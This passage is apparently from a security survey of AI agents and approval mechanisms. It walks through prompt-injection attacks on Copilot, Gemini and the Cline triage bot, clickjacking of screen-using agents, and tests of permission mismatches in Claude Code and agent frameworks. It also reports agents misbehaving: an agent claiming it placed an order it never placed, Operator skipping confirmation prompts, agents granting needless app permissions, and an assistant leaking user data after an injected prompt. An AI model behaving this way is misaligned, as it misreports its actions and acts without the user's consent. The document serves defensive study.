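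Zhou and colleagues looked for flaws across many products. They found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, about 41 per cent of which let any program use their tools without signing in. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database, with more than 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses that anyone could query.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the sign-in process on 119 servers that use OAuth. Every one had at least one flaw, and 96.6 per cent had a flaw in how applications register. These rates may not hold for OAuth servers in general. The 119 came from a pool of 2,428, and the researchers concentrated on servers that let applications register themselves. They also dropped 316 because strict company access controls kept them out. The remaining servers were ones a stranger could register with, which are likely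 to be weaker than average. Not every flaw lets an attacker into an account, and the researchers did not attempt attacks that would touch real users' data.

In its July 2026 release notes, Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecates open registration in favour of a system in which an application identifies itself by a web address where its details are published. Open registration still works for now, and proxies that accept it remain vulnerable to the original attack. Obsidian Security tested 78 MCP sign-in services and found that only three supported the replacement.

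### Prompts that arrive in a link

Some assistants accept a prompt as part of a web link. Clicking the link puts the prompt in the chat box, which makes prompts easy to share. This becomes dangerous when the page also submits the prompt without waiting for the user.

A link like this works almost exactly like cross-site request forgery, since the user's browser sends a stranger's request with the user's login attached. It is worse because a forged web request can only use the functions a site offers, such as changing a delivery address, while an attacker can write a prompt requesting anything the assistant can reach. It is also harder to defend against. Defences against prompt injection often try to separate the user's instructions from text in emails and web pages, but even a model that did this perfectly would follow the stranger's prompt, because it arrives as the user's message.

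The usual web defence, a secret in the site's own forms, doesn't work well for prompt links, because they are meant to come from outside the site. The simplest safeguard is to fill in the text and let the user press "Send". This gives the user a chance to read the text first, although someone in a hurry may not.

Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The victim only had to click one genuine Microsoft link. Copilot then ran the prompt in the link using the victim's logged-in session, which stayed active even after the victim closed the tab. According to Red Hot Cyber, Copilot sent out the victim's data a little at a time, in requests that looked harmless. The data could include the victim's name and location, the files they had recently opened, and details Copilot had stored from earlier conversations, according to iTnews' *Microsoft patches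 single-click Copilot data stealing attack*.

Varonis got past Copilot's safeguards against leaking data to outside addresses. SecurityWeek lists a repeated request and a chain of follow-up requests among the techniques. The safeguards apply after Copilot has accepted a prompt as the user's, so they might have stopped the leak, but they did not stop Copilot from accepting a request the user never made. Varonis reported the problem on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 13 January 2026.

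### "Thank you" as a trigger

An assistant can also treat a real message from the user as permission for something the message doesn't mention. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated this in 2025 with Gemini, Google's assistant. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim later asks about upcoming meetings, Gemini reads the invitation and answers normally. When the victim then types "thank you", Gemini opens a video-call link from the invitation, and the call starts streaming video from the victim's camera.

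The attack delays the action on purpose. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the case, notes that the planted instruction told the assistant to wait for a common courtesy such as "thank you". A safeguard that checked only whether the user had sent a message just before the action would let it through. But "thank you" doesn't answer a question or name an action, so it is weaker evidence of consent than even an answer to "Reply yes to continue". The attack doesn't always succeed, since it depends on Gemini retrieving the invitation when the user asks about their calendar.

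*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 demonstrations, including the video call. In others, Gemini deleted calendar events, revealed the user's location, or opened the windows and switched on the boiler in a flat with connected appliances. The attacks also worked when delivered through emails and shared documents. All the accounts and appliances belonged to the researchers.

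Nassi and colleagues rate 73 per cent of the threats they analysed as high to critical. The rating combines how much harm an attack could do with its "likelihood", which they calculate by averaging six scores. An attack scores high if it needs only a laptop, little skill and the victim's email address, and if an everyday request such as "show me my recent emails" sets it off. The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, which matters a great deal to a company deciding what to fix, but it doesn't measure how many people have been attacked.

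Google received the findings in February 2025 and asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that June, it called the techniques "theoretical", although they had worked on its live products, and described a high-priority effort to fix them. It had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers meant to detect injected instructions. Nassi and colleagues estimate that defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

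The confirmations address the failure most directly. If Gemini has to ask before it opens a video call, the user sees a question about the call, and a stray "thank you" is no longer enough to start it. This works only if the software accepts an answer to that question and nothing else. If the user answers in the same chat, an attacker could plant an instruction that triggers on "yes" as easily as on "thank you".

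### Tools that change after approval

Users usually first see an MCP tool as a name and a short description. Suppose a user connects a note-taking server, reads that one of its tools "saves a note", and clicks "always allow". The server supplies both the description and the code that runs, and its operator, or someone who has broken into it, can later replace either one. The client still has a permission for a tool of that name, so it may let the new version run without asking the user.

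Changing a tool's description can do harm even if the code stays the same. The user may read the description once, but the model processes it every time the client loads the tool, because it uses the description to determine what the tool is for. Someone who adds instructions to the description can therefore steer the assistant with text the user has no reason to look at again.

A client could guard against this by storing a digest of the description at approval and asking again if the digest changes. Kodathala and colleagues use the same idea to bind an approval to one tool call. The client's check would miss a change in behaviour that left the description the same. If the server is on someone else's computer, the client can't inspect its code, so a tool that "saves a note" could begin to save copies for a stranger. The only protection left is to limit what the server can access.

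*MCP Security Best Practices*, a third-party guide for 2026, cites OWASP for the claim that most clients don't compare tool descriptions from one session to the next, so a change can go unnoticed indefinitely. The July 2026 version of the standard helps clients keep up better by letting a server specify how long its list of tools stays valid and letting a client subscribe to notices of changes. These features alert the software that a tool has changed, but they don't prompt the user.

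The rules are stricter when a server runs on the user's own machine. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, a client that installs a server with one click must first show the user the whole command and get explicit approval. But install commands often name a program without specifying its version. A user who reads the whole command may still not know what will run, because that depends on what the publisher has released at the time.

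### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with a command-line version that developers can install by name. For about eight hours on 17 February 2026, anyone who did so also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for.

The incident began on 21 December 2025, when Cline's maintainers set up a bot, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests posted on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one, and the bot could run commands on the machine where it worked. A stranger could therefore write a title that the bot would treat as an instruction. In *Post-mortem*, the maintainers' account, Rizwan (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

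Considered alone, the bot's permissions were sensible. The maintainers let it read the project's code and write on its issues, but not change the code. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the job that published new versions every night, and that job had access to the keys for publishing Cline. Someone who controlled the bot could tamper with the store, wait for the nightly job to load the files, and get the keys. A stranger could therefore misuse the authority of two programs, first the bot and then the nightly job.

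Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, reported it privately on 1 January, but nobody acted on the report for more than five weeks. On 9 February he published *Clinejection*, his account of the problem, and within half an hour the maintainers had removed the bot and begun to replace their keys. They deleted the wrong key and left the exposed one active, but the management page they used to check their work showed no active keys. Eight days later someone used the exposed key to publish version 2.3.0.

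The tampered version differed from the previous one in its version number and one added instruction, which installed OpenClaw. StepSecurity, whose monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes, counted about 4,000 downloads before the maintainers replaced it. This figure counts downloads, though people often repeat it as the number of machines. Automated build systems may download the same package many times, and the count doesn't separate their downloads from those made by people.

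It is less certain how the attacker got the key. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done with the bot and confirms that a third party used the key, but doesn't present a record of the theft. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, concludes that someone found Khan's test code before he published his findings and used it against the real project. Khan denies having tested on Cline's own repository and says in the AI Incident Database that he worked on a copy. The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time that nobody knew who was responsible or what they wanted. The attacker still most likely got the key through the bot, since that fits the timing and nobody has offered a better explanation.

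Rizwan and Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs both judge the effect on users to have been low. Plate points out that the package installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. That judgement is fair, but the damage was small because of what the attacker chose to install. The attacker could have used the same key to publish something worse, and the release stayed available for more than seven hours after StepSecurity flagged it.

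The developers agreed to install Cline but got another agent as well. The maintainers agreed to a bot that sorted messages, but the permission they gave it also covered any command a stranger could get it to run. The bot ran unattended, so nobody was there to approve those commands.

The maintainers responded mostly by removing permissions. They removed the bot, and any successor will have read-only access and won't be able to run commands. Jobs that handle publishing keys no longer load files from the shared store. Each release now carries a cryptographic proof of the code and the job that produced it, so the package has no long-lived keys to steal. The maintainers didn't add an approval prompt for the bot's commands. Someone would have had to answer it for every new issue, and they had built the bot to save themselves that work.

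## Audits of shipped agents: whether the approved action is the one that runs

Cline's bot ran commands without needing anyone's approval. The coding assistants that developers use directly usually ask before they change a file or run a command, but the action that follows may not be the one the user meant to approve. In 2025 and 2026, security firms reported that approval prompts in several coding assistants could misdescribe the pending action. The vendors disagreed about whether this was a flaw in their products. Two papers from autumn 2026 tested a related problem, in which the prompt may be accurate but a different action runs after the user approves it.

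### Who is responsible for a misleading prompt

Checkmarx, a security company, sent reports of this kind to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*, Anthropic classified them as informational. Microsoft closed its report without a fix because the behaviour did not meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability.

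Wiz, another security company, reported a similar problem to six vendors in early 2026 and got more varied answers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated it as a vulnerability and fixed it. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had not released fixes when Wiz published its findings in July. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, replied that the case was "outside our threat model", meaning the product is not designed to withstand it. In its view, a user who trusts a project folder at the start of a session and then approves an edit is responsible for that decision.

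According to The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026), Anthropic also said it had added a warning for this situation to Claude Code in early February, as routine hardening, before Wiz's private report. There was no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

Anthropic's argument relies on the user having trusted the folder and approved the edit. The approval does little to support that argument, because the prompt named a harmless file and the edit changed a sensitive one. In one test of Claude Code, Wiz found that the model's reasoning had already identified what the file really was, but the prompt left this out. Wiz calls this a bypass of informed consent.

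The decision to trust the folder is a better argument, because projects contain programs, and opening a hostile project can harm a developer in ways that no assistant could prevent. But trusting a folder doesn't mean approving every edit. Claude Code asks about each one because people may want to work on a project and still refuse a particular change to their computer.

The trust prompt may not tell users much either. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes a comparison by the security company Adversa AI. Recent versions of Claude Code show the prompt "Is this a project you created or one you trust?", with yes as the default. An earlier version warned that the project could run code through MCP and let the user trust the folder with MCP switched off. Google's Gemini CLI lists the helper programs that a project would start, while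 GitHub's Copilot CLI doesn't mention them. Anthropic also declined Adversa AI's report as outside its threat model. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's replies to several such reports follow a pattern of treating the user's decision to trust something as the limit of what the product protects. Users need more information when more depends on a single answer, but Claude Code's prompt had become less informative.

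Two of the six tools in Wiz's report had problems that better wording would not have fixed. Windsurf wrote the change to disk before its "Accept" and "Reject" buttons appeared, so "Reject" could only undo it, and Augment showed no dialog at all.

Weng takes the vendors' replies to the 2025 reports as evidence that the field has no settled standard for what an approval should guarantee. Wiz treats it as an open design question whether an assistant should protect users from a deceptive project or leave that to their judgement. Its fairly modest advice is that vendors should work out which file a change will really reach before asking for approval, and flag any change outside the project. Three vendors have shipped fixes and Claude Code now shows a warning, so the products differ less than the companies' statements suggest.

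### Claude Code without an attacker

In September 2026, Wang gave Claude Code an ordinary task and a permission, then checked whether it did anything the permission didn't cover without asking again. The tests involved no attacker and no injected instructions, so a vendor can't attribute the failures to someone who planted deceptive material, as it can with a misleading prompt.

Each test placed a marked item, such as a line of text in a file, just outside what the permission covered. A run counted as a mismatch if the assistant reached the item without a new approval. Wang had written the permissions into Claude Code's settings beforehand, so nobody clicked "Allow". The boundary of each permission also follows Wang's own policy, which some users might not share.

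The git example from the formal definitions was one of these tests. Claude Code had permission to run one exact save command, and the project's hook added the private notes to the history in 9 of 20 runs, or 45 per cent. With only 20 runs, that rate is imprecise, and its 95 per cent interval is 26 to 66 per cent.

In ten of the other 11 runs, the model tried a narrower command that named only the source file. Claude Code refused it because it didn't match the approved text, even though it would have left the notes out. In the remaining run, the model never tried to save anything. The notes were included every time the approved command ran, so the 45 per cent rate mostly measures how often the model typed that command. It would probably change with a different model or task.

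Wang defines six classes of mismatch and tested one of them, the tool class, in two ways:

| Class | What happened | Mismatches | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Claude Code ran an approved test command, and the program it started opened a file that the permission didn't mention. | 20 of 20 (100%) | 84–100% |
| Session | Claude Code used a standing rule that represented permission from an earlier session, and did not ask again. | 20 of 20 (100%) | 84–100% |
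| Sub-agent | A helper agent ran a script that only the main assistant had permission to run. | 18 of 19 (95%) | 75–99% |
| Arguments | The approved git command also saved the private notes. | 9 of 20 (45%) | 26–66% |
| Tool: same name | An approved command for reading files started a different program with the same name, which altered a file. | 20 of 20 (100%) | 84–100% |
| Tool: different tool | With permission to visit one website through its web tool, Claude Code tried to reach another address from the command line, and its permission check refused. | 0 of 19 (0%) | 0–17% |
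| Description | The description meant for the approval prompt left out the name of the file that the command touched. | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3–30% |

The rates of 100 per cent largely reflect Claude Code's design. Its standing rules don't record the session in which the user created them, so the software has no basis for asking again in a new session. The 20 runs are useful because they show that this behaviour is normal for the product and not a rare glitch, but they don't show how often developers encounter it.

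The classes also differ in how serious they are. Users may well want a standing rule to outlast its session, but few would want permission to read files to also let an agent change them. In one run of a test of the second case, the model correctly reasoned that using its read permission to make a change would be a "backdoor", and decided not to write anything. But it had no way to know that the command it had just run was a substituted program, which had already altered the file.

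The low rate for descriptions also calls for caution, because the test only looked for the file's name in the text. "Tidy up notes.txt" would pass even if the command deleted the file. Wang accepts that only a study with people could show whether such descriptions mislead anyone.

An early version of the scoring counted a run as safe if Claude Code had refused any command during it, even when another command had already reached the marked item. A human check of a sample exposed the error, and correcting it raised the scope rate from 80 to 100 per cent. The reviewer could see the automatic verdict, so the check was not blind. The runs were also not fully independent, because all 138 began with extra plugin instructions and a summary of a previous session on the same computer. The intervals in the table may therefore understate the uncertainty in the rates.

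Wang tested one product and one model, in projects built to contain a trap, and does not claim that the rates predict how often mismatches happen elsewhere. The results come from a working draft that Wang had not yet submitted to a journal. Wang reports no contact with Anthropic.

An attempt to repeat the work on Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding assistant, failed because Wang found no approval step for individual commands in the mode that scripts can control. Once the operator had chosen a general level of access, everything within it seemed to run without a check. Wang could not rule out a configuration mistake. If the finding is right, the user's only decision in that mode is how much access to give at the start, so there is no approved command to compare with the one that runs.

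### An approval token that checks who is asking

Wang also built a defence against some of these mismatches. It is a token, a short code that records the circumstances in which a permission applies:

token = H_k(principal, agent, session, tool, h(arguments), scope, expiry)

H_k is a function that needs a secret key, k, so nobody without the key can produce a valid token. The other terms mean the same as in the formal definitions, and h is again a digest. A separate program, the mediator, creates and stores the token. Before each command runs, the mediator recalculates the token from the details of the new call. If any field has changed, the result matches no stored token and the mediator refuses the call.

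Claude Code already labels each call from a helper agent with the helper's identity, but its permission check ignores the label. The token includes the label, so a call from the helper produces a different code from a call by the main assistant. The token distinguishes sessions in the same way, but it has to add a session field, which Claude Code's standing rules lack.

Wang replayed the recorded calls from 118 runs through the mediator, leaving out the test with the same-named program. Sub-agent mismatches fell from 18 of 19 to none, and session mismatches from 20 of 20 to none. In six new live sessions, three for each class, the mediator again blocked every mismatched call.

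The session result is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Wang's test gave the token a made-up earlier session instead of recording a permission in one session and using it in a later one. The mediator detected that the real session was different, which shows that the comparison works, as expected.

It is also unclear how much the protection interferes with legitimate work. None of the six live sessions finished its task after the refusal, partly because the instructions for the helper test barred the main assistant from running the script itself. Wang did not test whether the mediator could accept a helper the user wanted and refuse an unwanted one. If every helper and new session needed fresh approval, the user would face many more prompts.

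In the git test, the token reduced mismatches only from 45 to 40 per cent. The difference was a single run in which the model had added a harmless command after the approved one. Claude Code had allowed the longer version, but the mediator required an exact match. In a live test, the mediator rejected five of the model's six commands and allowed the one that saved the private notes, because it matched the permission exactly.

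The mediator allowed the call because every field in it was correct and the hook ran only after the command had started. A token with more fields wouldn't help, because the unwanted effect came from the project, which the call does not describe. The test command that opened a forbidden file got past the mediator for the same reason, and the scope rate stayed at 100 per cent.

Asking again whenever the project had changed since the approval would not have helped here, because the hook was in place before the permission existed. Wang concludes that the software would have to examine hooks and scripts before it asks, and work out what the command would really do in that project. Wang did not try to build such an analysis. Weng's mediator has the same difficulty working out what disguised commands do.

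In the prototype, the secret key sits in a file that the agent's own user account can read, and the mediator doesn't control the tool Claude Code uses to read files. An agent that searched for the key could therefore find it and produce its own tokens. Wang says a real product would need to keep the key behind a proper barrier, such as a separate account or a hardware chip.

### Ten frameworks for building agents

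Unlike Claude Code, which is a finished product, many agents are built on frameworks, libraries that supply the common parts, including a way to pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of these runtimes in October 2026. They tested nine with a scripted stand-in for the language model, so the results depend on the framework's code and not on a model's behavior. The tenth, OpenClaw, which is the agent that the tampered Cline release installed, needs a real model to run, so they read its code instead.

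Suppose an agent built on one of these frameworks is about to pay €900 in rent. The framework stores the pending payment and pauses for the user's approval. When the user approves, another part of the software signals the framework to continue. If that part can supply a new amount or edit the stored one, the agent may make a different payment from the one the user approved.

The audit counted a framework as safe only if neither the software that resumes the run nor anyone who can write to its stored data could change the action. Letting the user edit the action before approving was not a fault. The researchers could measure this for eight approval mechanisms:

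- Three passed: the OpenAI Agents SDK, the MCP Python SDK, and the step in Microsoft's AutoGen that approves code before running it.
- One passed in part. Google's ADK rejected changes from the software that resumed the run, but someone who could write to its stored sessions could still alter the action.
- Four failed: LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and a mechanism in CrewAI.

Some of the four failures are more serious than others. In LangGraph and Agno, someone with access to the paused conversation could change the action and then approve it with a bare "approve". In CrewAI, the change had to come from other code the developer had installed, and Kodathala and colleagues rate that gap as low severity. All four require some access to the developer's system, which a stranger sending an email wouldn't normally have. They matter most if an attacker has already taken over the agent or can reach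 the interface that resumes it.

A pass means only that the framework sends the call the user approved. If that call were Wang's git command, the OpenAI framework would send it unchanged, and the hook would still add the notes.

*Loopjacking*, a 2026 paper by Adithyan Arun Kumar, reported that actions could change after approval in Agno versions up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues found the same behaviour in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the latest release they measured, though 3.1.3 fixed a related problem in which repeating an approved call ran it twice. By contrast, according to Wang's summary of Kumar's paper, OpenClaw released a fix that rebuilds the whole operation just before running it and checks it against the approval, and this blocked the change that Kumar tested.

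Even a call that can't be altered may run more than once. Five mechanisms used up an approval after one run but accepted it again if someone restored the saved data to an earlier point. The approvals had no single-use number or expiry time of their own, and the restored data had no record that the action had run. The approval steps in CrewAI and AutoGen avoided this by asking for new approval for every call.

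None of the seven mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues could test for flooding limited the number of requests within a run. In the five frameworks with a built-in pause, one model turn produced 20 pending approvals. An application could still set its own limit or show the requests a few at a time, but the frameworks' defaults give no protection from a flood.

None of the frameworks produced a record that an outsider could verify. They store an approval as an unsigned true-or-false value, so anyone who can edit the data can turn a refusal into an approval. If a user later denied approving a payment, the stored value would be weak evidence that they had. This finding comes from reading the frameworks' interfaces, and the paper reports such judgements separately from its measured counts.

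Kodathala and colleagues also tested other designs, which show that some of the gaps are not hard to close. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit computes a digest over the whole action, and it refused calls that had changed after approval. It also accepted 50 pending requests, since its documentation leaves limits to the surrounding application. The MCP Python SDK handled altered calls well, but its feature that lets a server ask the user a question produced the same approval request for two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to another account. Both went through when the answer was "accept". The server had written the question, and the software passed it on unchanged. Tying the approval to the action doesn't help a user who cannot tell from the prompt which action it is. Most of the frameworks lack the usual remedy, a prompt that trusted software writes from the action itself, and leave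 the wording to the developer.

The audit covers what each framework provides by default. A careful team could close several gaps by adding a single-use number to each approval and letting only a trusted service resume a run. The results don't show how many teams do this or how many finished products are exposed. The researchers also wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but did not run them. Like Wang's draft, the paper has not been peer reviewed. Kodathala and colleagues did not contact the maintainers, reasoning that the problem in Agno was already public and the rest were observations about design, so the maintainers have not had a chance to dispute the findings or say what they plan to fix.

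## Experiments on agents: misdirected clicks, permission pop-ups and unrequested tool calls

If an assistant pays the rent through a tool call, the software around it can compare the outgoing payment with the one the user approved. Some assistants instead look at a screenshot and send a mouse click to a position on the screen, so the click doesn't specify a payee or an amount. Its effect depends on what is at that position when it arrives. People have the same difficulty, and researchers measured it in people first.

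### Clickjacking experiments with people

In 2012 Huang and colleagues tested three clickjacking attacks and a defence on 2,064 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The attack that exposed the identity of anonymous web visitors succeeded 98 per cent of the time, the one that stole private data and email 47 per cent, and the one that switched on the webcam 43 per cent. In the webcam attack, participants saw a fake mouse pointer some distance from the real one. They thought they were skipping a loud video advert, but the real pointer was over the button that allowed webcam access.

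Huang and colleagues count a click as intended only if the user can see the whole button, the pointer shows where the click will land, and the screen stays still long enough for the user to react. People typically need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change, which gives an attacker time to swap one button for another.

The most widely used defence was a framing rule, which tells browsers not to display a site's page inside another site's page. Only about 15 per cent of the websites that Lekies and colleagues analysed in 2012 protected themselves against clickjacking. A framing rule can't protect buttons that are meant to appear on other sites, such as Facebook's "Like", and Huang and colleagues bypassed it on OAuth consent pages by using a separate window. An extra confirmation prompt can also fail, because a user who double-clicks may click both the button and the prompt.

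Huang and colleagues' defence, InContext, has the browser check before a sensitive click that the button and pointer are fully visible and that the screen hasn't just changed. The check takes at most 30 milliseconds. They call InContext very effective, but only against attacks where clickjacking works better than ordinary persuasion. A proposed web standard later adopted the core of this defence. *Clickjacking Revisited* then described five attacks on human perception that bypassed the proposed standard completely, with success rates between 20 and 99 per cent.

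### How an agent hits the wrong button

When an agent operates a computer, software repeatedly sends a screenshot to the model, receives an action such as "click at 450, 320", and performs the click. Framing rules stop one web page from loading inside another, but they don't stop another program's window from covering the browser or the model from mislocating a button. Ordinary access rules don't help much either, because without the screenshot, the coordinates don't show what is being clicked.

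Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, define the resulting failure. Let s′ be the screen as the model perceives it and a = f(s′) the click it chooses. A visual confused deputy event occurs when the model means to click one element but the coordinates belong to another on the real screen:

e_perceived ≠ e_actual

They identify three causes:

- **The model misreads the screen.** The screenshot is accurate, but the model picks the wrong button or the wrong position.
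- **The image is false.** An attacker has taken over the software that delivers the screenshot, and the model makes a sensible choice from an altered picture.
- **The screen changes in between.** The picture was accurate when the software took it, but something else is at that position when the click arrives.

Only some of these cases resemble Hardy's compiler, because a model that misreads the screen may simply have made a mistake. It is still reasonable to group them, since the wrong click affects the user in the same way and the log may look the same.

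It's unclear how often agents misread the screen. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 56.7 per cent of actions missing their target, but it comes from a benchmark of tool use, not their own experiments. They also cite a test of finding buttons in professional software, where GPT-4o scored 0.8 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 43.6 per cent. Both models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores are the part of the paper most likely to be out of date.

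To demonstrate the false image, Liu and colleagues made a screenshot that showed an "Acknowledge Alert" button where the real screen had "Admin: Reset Credentials". A script clicked that spot, and the reset dialog opened. No language model took part, so the demonstration did not measure how often a model would make that click.

They also built a check that runs outside the agent. It compares the part of the screen under the click with stored examples of permitted and restricted buttons. It also compares the model's written reasoning with stored examples, and blocks the click if either looks dangerous. For each of 260 real screenshots, they simulated one correct click and three wrong ones. The best version caught 87.4 per cent of the wrong clicks and blocked about 11 per cent of the correct ones. If these errors were independent, an agent making 20 correct clicks would have only about a 9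 per cent chance of finishing without being blocked. Asking the user about every blocked click would produce a lot of prompts.

An image of the button being clicked often doesn't show whether the click is dangerous. A "Send" button looks the same whether the email contains a weekly report or stolen passwords. In 20 scenarios with neutral buttons like this, comparing images caught none of the dangerous clicks, while comparing the agent's reasoning caught all of them. But an attacker who controls the agent's software might be able to falsify that reasoning. The check also ignores typed text and judges each click separately, so it can miss a harmful email or a series of clicks that is harmful only as a whole.

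### Six seconds between looking and clicking

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay between an agent's screenshot and its click, during which the screen can change. On ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A person may notice a new window and stop before clicking, but the agent in this experiment didn't check the screen again before it clicked. A faster model would shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

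Xu then tested what happens if the screen changes one second after the screenshot. Xu assumed that the attacker was already running a program in the user's desktop session, for example through a malicious app. Such a program could often do harm without any agent, so the results are better evidence of what agents fail to notice than of how likely the attack is. Each figure below comes from 45 trials without a defence.

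| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A window covers the intended button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| The web page changes with no visible sign | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

In the trials with a covered button, Claude reported that it had pressed "Place Order" when it had clicked the attacker's window. A user who read that report would think the order had gone through.

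The covered-button results don't support Xu's claim that the vulnerability is "model-agnostic". The window lay where Claude tended to click, but GPT-4o and Qwen clicked lower and often missed it. Xu expects that an attacker who moved the window would succeed almost every time with those models too, but didn't test this. The invisible change is stronger evidence of a general problem, since it usually worked on all three models. A more capable model might not do better, because the screenshot contains no sign of the change.

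The defence Xu tested takes a fresh screenshot just before each click and cancels the click if the picture has changed. It added less than a tenth of a second. With Claude, it stopped all 180 clicks that followed a visible change, but half of those trials used a small banner or a warning dialog, neither of which had redirected any clicks without the defence. A genuine notification could look much like the banner, so the check might cancel many legitimate clicks on a busy desktop. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 harmless runs, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in ten.

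The defence stopped one of 45 clicks when the page changes were invisible, and only because the browser happened to flicker. Xu proposes also comparing the page's underlying structure, but hasn't built or tested this.

### A payment on the way to a blog

In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Microsoft researchers Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) describe a misdirected click by Operator, OpenAI's commercial agent for using websites. They asked Operator to enter a blog and summarise the latest post. The page had one visible button, "Enter the blog". When Operator clicked it, the click submitted a hidden form that made a simulated payment on another site. Operator did not ask the user to confirm.

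Jones and colleagues attribute this to the delay between Operator's screenshot and its click, but their description suggests a simpler explanation, that the hidden form was there from the start. If so, a second screenshot would have shown the same harmless-looking button, and Operator would have read it correctly both times. The case fits Liu and colleagues' definition but none of their three causes, because the screenshot was accurate and the screen itself was misleading. This is classic clickjacking against an agent. Because the form belonged to another site, a framing rule on that site might well have stopped the attack.

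The case is a single demonstration with no success rate. Jones and colleagues reported it to OpenAI, which has since added mitigations, so it is not evidence about current products. Jones and colleagues recommend checking what a button does just as it is clicked and making the user log in again before a payment. They didn't test either measure, but the second looks promising because it doesn't depend on the agent detecting the attack.

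In tests, Operator's confirmation questions were also unreliable. When the user mentioned a motor impairment, the agent went through confirmation prompts by itself. In another test, it said it would ask before submitting a form, then filled in the user's name and phone number from a file on the computer and sometimes submitted the form without asking. If the model decides when to ask, a change in wording may be enough to stop it from asking.

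### Agents that answer permission pop-ups

A phone's permission pop-ups come from the operating system, so the model doesn't decide whether they appear. But an agent that operates the phone can tap "Allow" itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a study from August 2026, reports 1,072 trials of how agents answer these pop-ups. The researchers gave four models ordinary tasks in five Android apps and inserted a realistic pop-up at the third step. No attacker was involved. Each pop-up belonged to one of four levels, which the clock app illustrates for a user who wants a morning alarm:

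1. **Needed:** notifications, without which the alarm can't alert the user.
2. **Weakly relevant:** location, to update the time zone and show the weather.
3. **Irrelevant:** contacts, to share alarms with friends.
4. **Excessive risk:** the microphone, to stop the alarm by voice.

An agent should allow requests at the first level and refuse the others or refer them to the user. Three outside experts mostly agreed with this classification, but they disputed one request, for phone access while looking up a contact, which the researchers had classed as needed.

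The researchers ran the trials first with no advice about permissions, then with a short reminder to ask whether the task required the permission, and then with a four-step procedure that ended in refusal unless the permission was strictly necessary. The table shows the share of requests each model allowed.

| Model | Needed: no advice | Needed: reminder | Needed: procedure | Needless: no advice | Needless: reminder | Needless: procedure |
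|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (thinking) | 100% | 94.0% | 31.8% | 69.2% | 22.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 95.5% | 92.6% | 52.9% | 56.1% | 18.2% | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 68.2% | 27.9% | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 34.9% | 16.2% | 25.6% | 2.6% | 0% |

The procedure nearly eliminated unnecessary permission grants, but mostly by making the agents refuse almost everything. With GPT-5, a clock app would be denied access to the microphone, but it might also be denied the permission it needs to sound an alarm. The reminder worked better for Gemini and Qwen, which kept most of their necessary grants and made far fewer unnecessary ones.

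The trade-off may not be inevitable. In a smaller test with eight calendar tasks, Gemini allowed every needed request and no irrelevant ones after seeing a few worked examples. Doubao did equally well there with a structured procedure, but in the full test it had allowed only 14 per cent of needed calendar requests with the same procedure. Results that vary this much between similar tests are a weak basis for relying on a prompt. Developers can also change these models' tendencies through training, so the percentages may already be out of date for newer versions.

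The agents' decisions also depended on details that should not have decided the matter, such as their current task. When the calendar app asked for access to contacts in order to share playlists, the agents allowed it in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and 43 of 56 during a calendar task. The request made no sense in either case. In some of its reasoning, Gemini wrote that the connection was unclear and that it had to press "Allow" to continue, although "Don't allow" was on the same screen. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

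### Whose consent is it?

When an agent taps "Allow" on a permission pop-up, the phone treats the tap as the owner's decision, even though the owner may never have seen the pop-up. The app then keeps its access until someone revokes it. Under Weng's trusted-path condition, the tap isn't a valid approval because the agent answered for the owner.

Some of these taps arguably count as the user's consent. Someone who asks for a morning alarm presumably wants it to ring, so the request arguably covers notifications. It is much harder to argue that it also covers letting the clock use the microphone. Consent can be doubtful even when a permission is needed for the task. The researchers classed the microphone as needed for joining a Zoom meeting, but they accept that someone may join without meaning to speak.

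In doubtful cases, the agent's tap is a guess about what the user would say. A good guess could spare the user many prompts, but the user still hasn't decided anything. In this experiment, referring the question to the user counted as a correct answer, but the agents had no command for doing so. Their available actions included tapping, typing and going back. The results therefore measure how agents guess, and an agent that could ask the user might do better.

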